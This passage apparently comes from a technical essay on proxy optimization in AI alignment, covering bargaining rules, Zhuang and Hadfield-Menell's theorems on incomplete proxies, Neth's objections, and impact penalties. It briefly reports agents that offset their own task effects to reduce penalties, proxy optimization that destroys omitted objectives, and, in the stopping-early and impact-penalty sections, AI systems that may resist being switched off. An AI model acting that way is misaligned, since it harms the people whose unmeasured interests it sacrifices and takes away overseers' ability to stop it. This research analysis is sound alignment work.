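This measure equals the worst gain when ε = 0 and the average gain when ε = 1/n. At ε = 0.1, it is −1.4 for the change to (9, 9, 1) and about 19.1 for the change to (100, 100, 3.9), so only the first change counts as a harm. At ε = 0.2, the measure is positive for the first change too, at 0.2. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) mentions similar mixtures in bargaining theory, called "generalized Gini" rules, which combine the sum with the minimum. The drawback of mixing the two is that units matter again, because a minimum weight of 10% means something different for yards than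 for feet.

Another option is to leave the weights open and let someone choose later. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that could earn more by exploring for new deposits but might then fail to fulfill its contracts. Nobody knows how much a broken contract would damage the company's reputation. They suggest that a learning agent find the best policy for each of many possible levels of damage, so that managers can choose among them. The no-loss test, by contrast, would reject any policy that damages the company's reputation at all.

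The derivation works for levels too. The worst level is the lowest weighted total of the scores, so maximin maximizes the total under the least favorable weights. If we read the weights as the chances of becoming each person, as in Harsanyi's argument, maximin amounts to assuming that the observer will certainly be the worst-off.

### Bargaining from a default

Economists have studied gains over a default most thoroughly in bargaining theory, where the default is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in various ways. He sets each person's utility without cooperation to zero and leaves the units arbitrary. He proposes the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains, (s₁ − d₁)(s₂ − d₂), among agreements in which neither person loses. Here sᵢ is person i's utility under the agreement and dᵢ is their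 utility under the default. The restriction is necessary because two losses also have a positive product.

Nash derives the product from three conditions. No available agreement can be better for both people than the one chosen. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen must not change the result. If the situation is symmetric, both must gain equally. To prove that only the product works, he rescales the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have a sum above 2, since a lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a symmetric square with one side on the line where the sum is 2. In that square, the conditions require (1, 1), and removing the points that weren't originally available leaves the choice unchanged.

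Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each item has a utility for each of them, so the pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In his solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

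With the same numbers, the largest possible total gain is 18. Several trades reach it, because Bill and Jack value the whip, the bat and the hat equally. In one of them, Bill gives up only the book and takes everything Jack owns, so Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. No other trade is better by total gain, because the total does not depend on who gains.

The egalitarian solution of Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the rule that maximizes the worst gain. In the standard bargaining model, where players can discard utility above the default, it gives everyone the largest equal gain available. Under this rule, Bill and Jack would each gain 6.75 on average, through a lottery between Nash's trade and one in which Jack keeps the knife.

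A fourth rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, compares each person's gain over the default with the largest gain that person could have had. It maximizes the smallest value of (sᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ), where aᵢ is the most that person i could get without anyone else falling below the default.

Nash notes that his utility numbers are arbitrary, so the table also shows what each rule chooses after all of Jack's numbers triple. All gains are in the original units, with Bill's first.

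| Rule | Original numbers | Jack's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | (14, 4) to (20, −2) | (6, 7) to (12, 5) |
| Largest worst gain | (6.75, 6.75) | (13.2, 4.4) |
| Nash's product | (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (11.2, 5.3) | (11.2, 5.3) |

Tripling Jack's numbers triples every product, so the same outcome still has the largest product. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the factor of three cancels out of the fraction. The egalitarian outcome changes a great deal, because Jack's gains now look three times as large and the rule compensates by giving more to Bill. Kıbrıs explains that this rule treats the parties' payoffs as comparable.

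*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a basic division in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no concrete meaning, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as measures of something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

Independence from units also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prize that can't be divided. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select a fifty-fifty lottery, whether the prize is one dollar for either party or one dollar for the first and ten for the second. If a dollar means the same to both, this ignores the fact that the second party would gain ten times as much by winning. A designer who has good common units for the objectives would discard that information by using either rule.

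Under the egalitarian rule, unlike the others, nobody ends up with less when new options become available and the default stays the same. Kıbrıs shows that the egalitarian rule is the only one that has this property, is symmetric, satisfies a weak form of Pareto optimality and does not depend on where each scale has its zero. Under Nash's product, new options can leave one party worse off, though never below the default.

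Nash's product lies between the sum and the minimum in how much it favors those who have gained little. Moore and colleagues, whose survey participants preferred the product to the sum, place all three rules on a scale of aversion to inequality, where the sum is at 0, the product is at 1, and the minimum is the limit as aversion grows without bound. They measure utilities from zero in their comparison, so the same rules would give different results if utilities were measured from a different default.

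In Nash's problem the default is easy to justify, because either party can refuse to trade. It is harder to justify when bargaining theory is used as a theory of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the default reflects how strong the parties would be without an agreement, there is very little room for redistribution. Similarly, if the default for four objectives is (1, 6, 6, 5) and the first can rise only when the second falls, a rule that forbids losses excludes (3, 4, 6, 5), regardless of why the first objective was at 1.

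## When an omitted objective falls and when the total falls

The parties in Nash's bargaining problem can refuse a bad agreement, but nothing similar protects an omitted objective, because the agent's proxy doesn't depend on it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, we can prove what happens to such an objective when an agent maximizes the proxy. We can also prove when overall value falls, but only under much stronger assumptions.

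### A world with limited resources

The model describes each outcome s by a list of L scores, one for each objective, or "attribute" of the world that a human cares about. Score i can't fall below a lower bound bᵢ. A cost function C measures how far an outcome exceeds the available resources, so the agent can bring about only outcomes with C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and rises whenever one score rises and the others stay the same, so raising any objective uses resources and lowering one frees some.

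The human's true utility U(s) also rises with every score. It can be any continuous function that does so, but in most of the examples below it is the total of the scores. The proxy depends on fewer than L of the scores and rises with each of those.

The agent starts at the default and changes the world gradually, passing only through outcomes the resources allow, until the proxy is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the agent as a black box, so the human knows that the proxy will approach its maximum but not which route the agent will take.

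Economists studied a similar problem much earlier. In Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the worker's costs usually depend only on total effort. Higher pay for one task then draws some attention away from the others. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the resource limit has the same effect.

### Why omitted objectives end at their minimum

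Theorem 1 of the paper is that if the agent's path converges to some outcome s*, every omitted objective is at its lower bound in s*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted objective k ends above its lower bound at s*, where the agent has made the proxy as high as possible. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves the proxy the same, because the proxy doesn't depend on k, but reduces the cost, because C rises with every score. Since C is continuous, the freed resources are enough to raise some objective j that the proxy does depend on by a small amount δ. The proxy is then higher than its maximum at s*, which is a contradiction, so k can't have ended above its lower bound.

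If the default is the starting point and k starts above its bound, k's gain is bₖ − dₖ, which is negative, so the worst gain is negative too. Rohin Shah, commenting on the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, described the mechanism as the AI system taking whatever resources an attribute was using and applying them elsewhere.

If the feasible outcomes form a closed and bounded set, the omitted objectives approach their lower bounds even if the agent's path never settles on one outcome. The agent might drift forever among several outcomes that score equally well on the proxy, but the argument above applies to each of them.

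The proof does not use human utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore covers a case the original model excludes, in which people care only about x and use y as a proxy because the two have been correlated. If x and y compete for resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, even if the two were closely correlated before. This is one explanation of why a correlation can disappear under optimization.

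The result depends mainly on the assumption that lowering any objective frees resources. In a published review for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, one reviewer complained that a casual reader might overlook this assumption. The reviewer restated Theorem 1 roughly as follows: if moving in some direction always leaves more to be gained in other directions, an optimal agent will move as far as it can in that direction. This restatement makes the theorem sound nearly trivial, but it also shows why the result is so general.

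### When overall value falls as well

Total utility can rise while an omitted objective falls, so Theorem 1 doesn't establish overall harm. Neth gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. From (3, 2), where utility is 7, an agent that maximizes y gives up x. If x can't go below 0, the agent ends at (0, 5) with a utility of 10. If x can go as low as −5, it ends at (−5, 10) with a utility of 15. Utility rises as x falls because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

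For overall value to fall, such trades must eventually become bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every utility level u, however low, the set of outcomes that the resources allow and that are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. Here, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So an agent that keeps moving the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or make things worse than u. Neth's example fails the condition because an agent could keep lowering x and raising y without ever doing either.

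Theorem 2 is that Compactness holds if and only if maximizing an incomplete proxy can push utility arbitrarily low. More exactly, the second condition is that for any utility level u, any proxy that omits at least one objective, and any omitted objective k, maximizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below if k's lower bound is low enough.

The main step of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some outcome p has the highest proxy value among the outcomes worth at least u. Lowering k from its level in p and spending the freed resources on an objective in the proxy gives a higher proxy value than any outcome worth at least u can have. An agent that maximizes the proxy must therefore end up at an outcome worth less than u. This step works only if k can still fall from its level in p, so the theorem requires a low enough lower bound on k.

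Compactness is hard to check directly, so the paper also gives a sufficient condition based on what it calls sensitivity. The sensitivity of an objective is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much utility the next unit of resources would add if the agent spent it on objective i. Compactness holds if three things are true. Each objective's sensitivity must never rise as its score rises, and must shrink toward zero. The cost and value of one objective must not depend on the scores of the others. And every objective must cost at least some fixed amount per unit.

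Sensitivity can shrink because people value further units less or because further units take more resources to produce. In Armstrong's grid, the robot's own reward included diminishing returns, which led it to visit both squares. Here the proxy omits them, so the agent keeps adding to what the proxy measures long after further units have stopped being worth much, and it gets less and less value from the resources it uses.

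### A content recommender with four objectives

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, true utility is the sum of ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The squared scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is A + B and no score can go below 0.

The agent maximizes A + B by spending everything on those two objectives equally. It ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a total of 14.14, wherever it starts, so the total falls only if it was above 14.14 to begin with. The total falls from 16 if the agent starts at (3, 3, 5, 5) and rises from 12 if it starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), but diversity and well-being fall to zero in both cases.

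The path the agent takes also matters. Suppose it starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), raises A and B together, and lowers C and D only when it can't raise the proxy any other way.

| Outcome | Proxy (A + B) | Total | Gain of C and of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 5), the default | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 | −1.26 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | −4 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | −5 |

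The default leaves some resources unused, so the agent can begin with a Pareto improvement that raises the total to 20, the highest possible. After that, the agent can raise A and B only by lowering C and D. The total stays above its default until the agent reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), where diversity and well-being have each lost four of their five points. Someone watching only for the total to fall below its default would see no warning until the last 0.14 points of the proxy's increase.

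In this example, an objective with score s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, so small trades between objectives hardly change the total. At (7, 7, 1, 1), C and D are seven times as sensitive as A and B, so giving up a small amount of diversity raises ad revenue by only a seventh of that amount.

Adding another objective to the proxy helps the total more reliably than it helps any objective still omitted. If the proxy were A + B + C, the agent would end with 5.77 on each of those three and 0 on D, well-being. From (3, 3, 5, 5), the total would rise from 16 to 17.32, but well-being would still lose all 5 points.

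Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its total can't become arbitrarily low. Resource use depends on the sum of the squared scores, so a score of −3 uses as many resources as a score of 3. Even if negative scores were possible, the agent would gain nothing by pushing diversity below 0, and the total would still end at 14.14.

### Picking the right objectives for the proxy

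Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for ways to make an incomplete proxy useful. They define an "efficient" robot because an agent that wastes resources could do damage for very little gain in the proxy. An efficient robot never chooses an outcome if another feasible outcome has at least as high a proxy value and keeps every objective at least as close to its starting score, with at least one closer.

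Theorem 3 applies to this robot when the human builds the proxy from the J objectives that are most sensitive at the start. The proxy is the true utility function with the omitted scores frozen at their starting values. The theorem guarantees that, close enough to the start, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because the robot moves resources from objectives where they do less good to objectives where they do more. This benefit is proportional to how far the robot moves. The possible error from changing sensitivities grows with the square of that distance, which makes it negligible for small moves.

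One step of the proof shows that an efficient robot never raises an omitted objective. If it did, it could return that objective to its starting score, which would free resources, leave the proxy unchanged and bring the world closer to where it began. Its original choice would then not have been efficient. So even when the human has picked the proxy well and the total is certain to rise, each omitted objective either stays the same or falls.

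Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses all of the resources. A and B each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while C and D each have a sensitivity of only 1/14, so A and B are the right objectives to put in the proxy. The total rises from 16 to 18.81 at (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) and reaches its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). Diversity and well-being (C and D) fall throughout, and each loses 2. Reaching the maximum total requires these losses, so an agent that maximized true utility directly would cause them too.

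Because the guarantee is only local, the human has to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising if the human updates the proxy often enough, until the J + 1 most sensitive objectives are equally sensitive. In another version, the human repeatedly puts the most and least sensitive objectives into the proxy while the robot holds the rest fixed, and the process converges to the best possible outcome. At each step the robot moves resources from the least sensitive objective to the most sensitive one, so an objective can fall even though the proxy includes it.

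Neth doubts that anyone could carry out this second procedure, since calculating sensitivities requires knowing true utility, and people use proxies because they can't measure it. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made the same objection and added that the human would also need to know the cost function. The reviewer noted that a human who knew the utility function could simply give it to the robot.

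### Holding omitted objectives fixed, or switching the robot off

A more direct way to protect the omitted objectives is to require the robot to leave them unchanged. Proposition 2 of the paper shows that this also protects the total. If the proxy is true utility with the omitted scores fixed at their starting values, and the robot keeps them there, the proxy equals true utility in every outcome the robot can reach, so any rise in the proxy is also a rise in true utility.

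The protection doesn't extend to objectives inside the proxy. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 6, 5, 5) and the robot holds C and D at 5. The best it can do is (5, 5, 5, 5), which raises the total from 17 to 20 but lowers engagement quality from 6 to 5. The worst gain is therefore −1, on an objective that the human included in the proxy.

Holding things fixed can also be the wrong goal. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gave the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. A robot that must keep the height constant will have to keep cutting the tree. The requirement makes sense only when nothing but the robot changes the world. Practical impact penalties have the same problem, which is why the choice of default matters so much in their design.

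Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a human who can switch the robot off at regular intervals and assumes the worst about what it will do. The robot might raise one proxy objective at a tiny rate ε while lowering an omitted objective at the enormous rate 1/ε. This counts as optimizing the proxy because the proxy is rising, but true utility falls however briefly the robot runs. The maximin choice is therefore to switch the robot off at once, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3).

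This applies maximin to the robot's possible behaviors, not to the objectives. Planning for the worst case makes sense against an opponent like the one who lays landmines, but a robot that ignores diversity has no reason to destroy it when it gains nothing by doing so. The paper calls the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising" and introduces the efficient robot to avoid it.

Similarly, ranking outcomes by their worst gain never places running the robot above switching it off, even when the robot is efficient. An omitted objective never rises, so the worst gain is at most zero, which switching the robot off already achieves. The Pareto improvement from (3, 3, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5, 5) only ties with doing nothing. A designer who wants that improvement could instead use the worst gain as a constraint, ruling out every outcome in which an objective loses and choosing the highest total among the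 rest.

### Neth's objections and alternatives

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to identify the cases in which maximizing a proxy is harmful. In his example of happiness x and beauty y, with the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, maximizing x leads to about (4.25, 0). This lowers the total when starting from (3, 3) but raises it when starting from (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

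Starting from (2, 2), the total stays above its initial value of 4 only because beauty can't go below 0. The margin is small: if beauty could fall to −0.27, happiness would reach only about 4.26, and the total would end just below 4. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end near −5.7, because happiness can never exceed 4.33 however much beauty the agent gives up. Theorem 2 is correct about these cases, but it doesn't establish whether real lower bounds are low enough to make the total fall.

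Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. If no outcome can be worth less than u, then every outcome the resources allow is worth at least u, and the set of these outcomes is unbounded once we ignore the lower bounds. Neth replaces the total x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks outcomes in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the agent still goes to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3). It seems wrong for the diagnosis to depend on a change that affects neither what the agent does nor which outcomes people prefer.

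Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every outcome where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it can't lead to the best outcome when this condition holds. In the example, the best outcome is about (3.32, 3.32), with a total of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds.

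Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the features were parties negotiating over limited resources, a good settlement would not leave all the parties that the proxy ignores with nothing. But "nothing" here means the lower bound, whereas Nash's solution guarantees each party at least the default. An outcome can therefore satisfy Minimal Balance and still leave an omitted feature far below where it started.

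When Minimal Balance fails, optimizing a proxy can also maximize true utility while reducing a feature the proxy omits. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Both the proxy and true utility are highest at about (0, 3.58). Moving there from (1, 1) raises utility from 3 to about 7.17 but lowers x from 1 to 0.

The second condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the status quo. It requires that some omitted feature start above its minimum and matter so much that every feasible outcome with it at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy must then leave people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no feasible outcome without beauty has a total above 4.25. It fails from (2, 2). Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded",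 so there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is an empirical claim, and is more plausible for a well-run university department than for a badly neglected one.

Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for the total to fall. In the recommender example, the total falls from 16 at (3, 3, 5, 5) to 14.14, although neither omitted objective meets the condition by itself. An outcome with no diversity and 5.77 on each of the other objectives has a total of 17.32, which is better than the start, and the same is true of an outcome with no well-being. It would be enough for every outcome with all the omitted objectives at their minimum to be worse than the start, which is a weaker condition, because Theorem 1 guarantees that these objectives all reach their minimum together.

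### How much each condition assumes about utility

Many people doubt that value comes in exact quantities, so Neth also asks which changes to the utility numbers would leave each condition unaffected. Compactness still holds after a change of zero point or unit, but it can fail after other changes that preserve the ranking of outcomes. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, which can be incomplete. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best. Whether an omitted objective falls doesn't depend on the utility function.

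| Condition | Result of maximizing the proxy | What must be meaningful about utility | Holds from (3, 3)? | Holds from (2, 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted objective starts above its minimum | That objective loses | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal Balance | Utility ends below the best possible | Which outcomes are best | Yes | Yes |
| Actual Balance | Utility ends below the start | The ranking of outcomes | Yes | No |
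| Compactness | Utility ends arbitrarily low if an omitted objective can fall far enough | Numbers, apart from their zero and unit | Yes | Yes |

Like the others, the condition in the first row assumes that objectives compete for resources and that the agent optimizes fully. Its advantage is that people can apply it without agreeing on how much beauty is worth. But it holds in almost any realistic case, so by itself it gives little guidance about which proxies to avoid.

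Neth measures the harm with two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to, which is the regret from the earlier table of criteria. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the status quo minus the utility that the proxy leads to, or the total gain with its sign reversed. In the happiness and beauty example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 from either starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, an improvement, from (2, 2).

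If finding and maximizing the true utility function would cost c, it is worth doing when c is no greater than the ideal loss. But neither ideal loss nor actual loss measures how the loss is distributed across objectives. Starting from (2, 2), beauty falls to zero even though the actual loss is negative.

### Objectives that help one another

All of these results assume that lowering an omitted objective frees resources for the rest. That assumption can fail when objectives support each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the standard distinction in economics. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

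Only strong complementarity prevents the harm. Theorem 1 still holds if the omitted objective somewhat reduces the resources the others need but uses more than it saves. It fails when keeping some of the omitted objective takes fewer resources overall than keeping none.

Suppose the scores x and y can't be negative and must satisfy x² + y² − xy ≤ 12, and the proxy is x. The agent can raise x only to 3.46 when y is 0, but it can reach the maximum of 4 when y is 2. It therefore ends at (4, 2), with y above 0 even though the proxy doesn't depend on y. If the agent starts at (1, 1), both scores rise, which is a Pareto improvement. If it starts at (2, 3), y falls by 1 but the total rises from 5 to 6. If it starts at (3.4, 3.4), y falls by 1.4 and the total falls from 6.8 to 6.

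With complementarity, optimization moves an omitted objective to the level most useful to the proxy instead of to its lower bound, so an objective that starts above that level still falls. For example, if journals rejected careless papers, a department that maximized its publication count would keep only as much quality as the journals demanded.

### Proxies with the wrong weights

A proxy can also do harm when it includes every objective. Cross and colleagues study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every objective but weigh them differently from how people do. Maximizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto boundary, so it never wastes resources. They prove that some tradeoff proxy leads to a value of at most η if and only if some point on the boundary is worth at most η. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction,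 but for some weighting of the two, it sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

In the recommender example, optimizing a proxy that gives C and D a tenth of the weight of A and B moves the objectives from (3, 3, 5, 5) to about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70). The total falls from 16 to 15.48, and diversity and well-being each lose 4.3. This is only slightly better than omitting them. However, Cross and colleagues' result concerns which proxies exist, and they note that it does not show how likely training is to produce a bad one.

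### Stopping early

The theorems about losses describe only the result of full optimization, not what happens if an agent stops earlier, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm begins. In his example, an agent that starts at (2, 2) and leaves beauty alone can raise happiness to 4 before the resources run out. If it stops there, the total is 6 and beauty has lost nothing. Optimizing fully would bring the total down to 4.25.

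Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from a baseline, which is a mixture of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's goals. They show that even when a proxy can carry only a little information about the true reward, some choice of proxy and optimization strength lets the agent beat this baseline in expectation, provided the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value. The result doesn't specify how much optimization is right. It also concerns only the expected value of a single reward, so one part of what the designer wants could still get worse.

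Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means maximizing the best available proxy, stopping as soon as true utility starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether things were getting better or worse, not by how much. Even this may be hard to tell, because the damage may appear only after a delay, or a natural disaster may lower utility while the proxy is still helping. An AI system may also resist being switched off.

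The stopping rule also depends only on overall utility. From (3, 3, 5, 5) in the recommender example, it can work perfectly, because the total starts to fall at (5, 5, 5, 5), when diversity and well-being do. But from (1, 1, 7, 7), the total rises until (5, 5, 5, 5) while both omitted objectives decline, and the rule doesn't call for stopping before then. Someone would have to monitor diversity and well-being separately to prevent those losses. That is probably hard, since otherwise the designers could have included them in the proxy from the start.

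## Impact penalties: which default they use and how they add up losses

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward whenever the agent changes the world. Designers use it when they can't list every objective that matters, hoping it will protect most of the ones they left out.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version, U = u − μR, where u is the AI's task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much the impact counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the form that later work mostly follows. At each step, the agent receives

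task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world (no longer a list of scores), s′ is the default state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is a coefficient that the designer chooses.

A strict ban on irreversible changes would be simpler than a penalty, and close to holding omitted objectives fixed. Krakovna and colleagues object that it is too inflexible. A robot can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty weight β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for making the omelette.

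### Three defaults and where they go wrong

The simplest default is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and removing the sushi from the belt doesn't shorten its route. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. With this default, two of the three penalties in the study led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, preventing a change that it hadn't caused and that the customer wanted.

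The starting state can also be too low a standard if people are already improving things. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a grid world in which people keep moving the state toward a better position. With one set of parameters, the world is worth about 4.1 if frozen in its starting state and about 7.8 without the agent, because people's later work adds 3.7. An agent that froze the world would cause no loss relative to the starting state, but Marklund and colleagues would still call the result detrimental because their threshold is the value of a world without the agent.

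Both problems disappear if the default is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar default, a world in which nobody successfully turned the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

Using inaction from the start as the default leads to a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own task. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the default, so the agent is penalized for every later step in which the vase is intact. Suppose the agent rescues the vase with 16 steps left and the penalty is 0.5 per step. The penalties add up to 8 if the agent leaves the vase safe, but only 1 if the agent puts it back on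 the belt, where it breaks after two steps. The agent keeps its reward either way. With several versions of the penalty, the trained agents put the vase back.

Marklund and colleagues' threshold avoids this because it compares how good two worlds are, not how different they are. If people want the vase, rescuing it is an improvement over the default. But that comparison requires the true reward function, and impact penalties are supposed to work without it.

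*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to remove the incentive to offset. At each step, the default is what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, given everything it has done so far. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

However, some offsetting is useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction as the default, the agent is penalized for the future broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't remove the penalty. Using inaction from the start as the default would encourage the agent to close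 the door, but also to put a vase it had rescued from a conveyor belt back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. They see three problems. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of a task, such as the intact vase, from the means of doing it, such as the open door. The agent would then be allowed to undo only the means.

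Both inaction defaults also assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that for an agent driving on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The car may already be moving when a person hands over control, so inaction from the start can be just as dangerous as stepwise inaction. If the default is bad enough, almost any loss counts as a gain by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a winding road, where the stepwise default includes a crash at every moment. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

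A better default would be a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but one that works for every task is hard to define. A model's policy before further training could also serve as the default.

In chaotic environments, even a harmless action can lead to a world very different from the default. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits, which happens to change the voter's mind and decide a close election. They don't think this should count as high impact, since many other small things could have had the same effect. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI. As far as anyone could predict beforehand, the choice of breakfast hardly changes either candidate's chance of winning. A penalty that compares two particular histories would be large for almost anything the agent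 did. Lindner and colleagues argue that such an agent would do nothing, and that lowering β enough to make it act would leave the penalty too weak to prevent real harm.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The second choice is how to turn many changes into the single number d. An older measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, considers only how hard it is to get back to the default state. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks by a fixed factor for every step the trip takes, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Unreachability is then

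d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The trouble is that this equals 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to take account of size. It considers every state x that the agent might want to reach, and averages the losses in reachability over all N states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The maximum with 0 means that a state which has become easier to reach adds nothing and can't cancel a loss elsewhere.

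In a test of the two measures, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner. Pushing it to the right is slower, but the agent can push it back later. Even then, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it never returns exactly to the starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, and an agent given that penalty pushed the box down. The relative reachability penalty is higher for pushing the box into the corner, because that makes many more states impossible to reach, and an agent given this penalty pushed the box to the right.

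Relative reachability can cause offsetting because it discounts states that take longer to reach. In the default, the vase has already broken, so states with a broken vase are close by. After the agent rescues the vase, those states are a few steps further away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a five-step delay reduces their reachability by about 5%, which counts as a loss even though nobody wants a broken vase. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, removing this discount stopped the offsetting. The agent could still break the vase, so those states remained fully reachable.

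Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which don't need to include the correct one. The attainable utility of each is the most reward that the agent could collect under it from a given state. Writing Vᵢ(s) for the attainable utility of goal i, Krakovna and colleagues express the penalty for n goals as

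d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

The original version adds up the absolute changes and divides the sum by the total attainable utility if the agent does nothing. This is the same as dividing the average change by the average attainable utility, so multiplying every goal's utility by ten doesn't change the result.

If we treat each goal's attainable utility as a score, its gain is gᵢ = Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s′). Relative reachability averages the losses and ignores the gains, while attainable utility preservation averages the absolute values of both.

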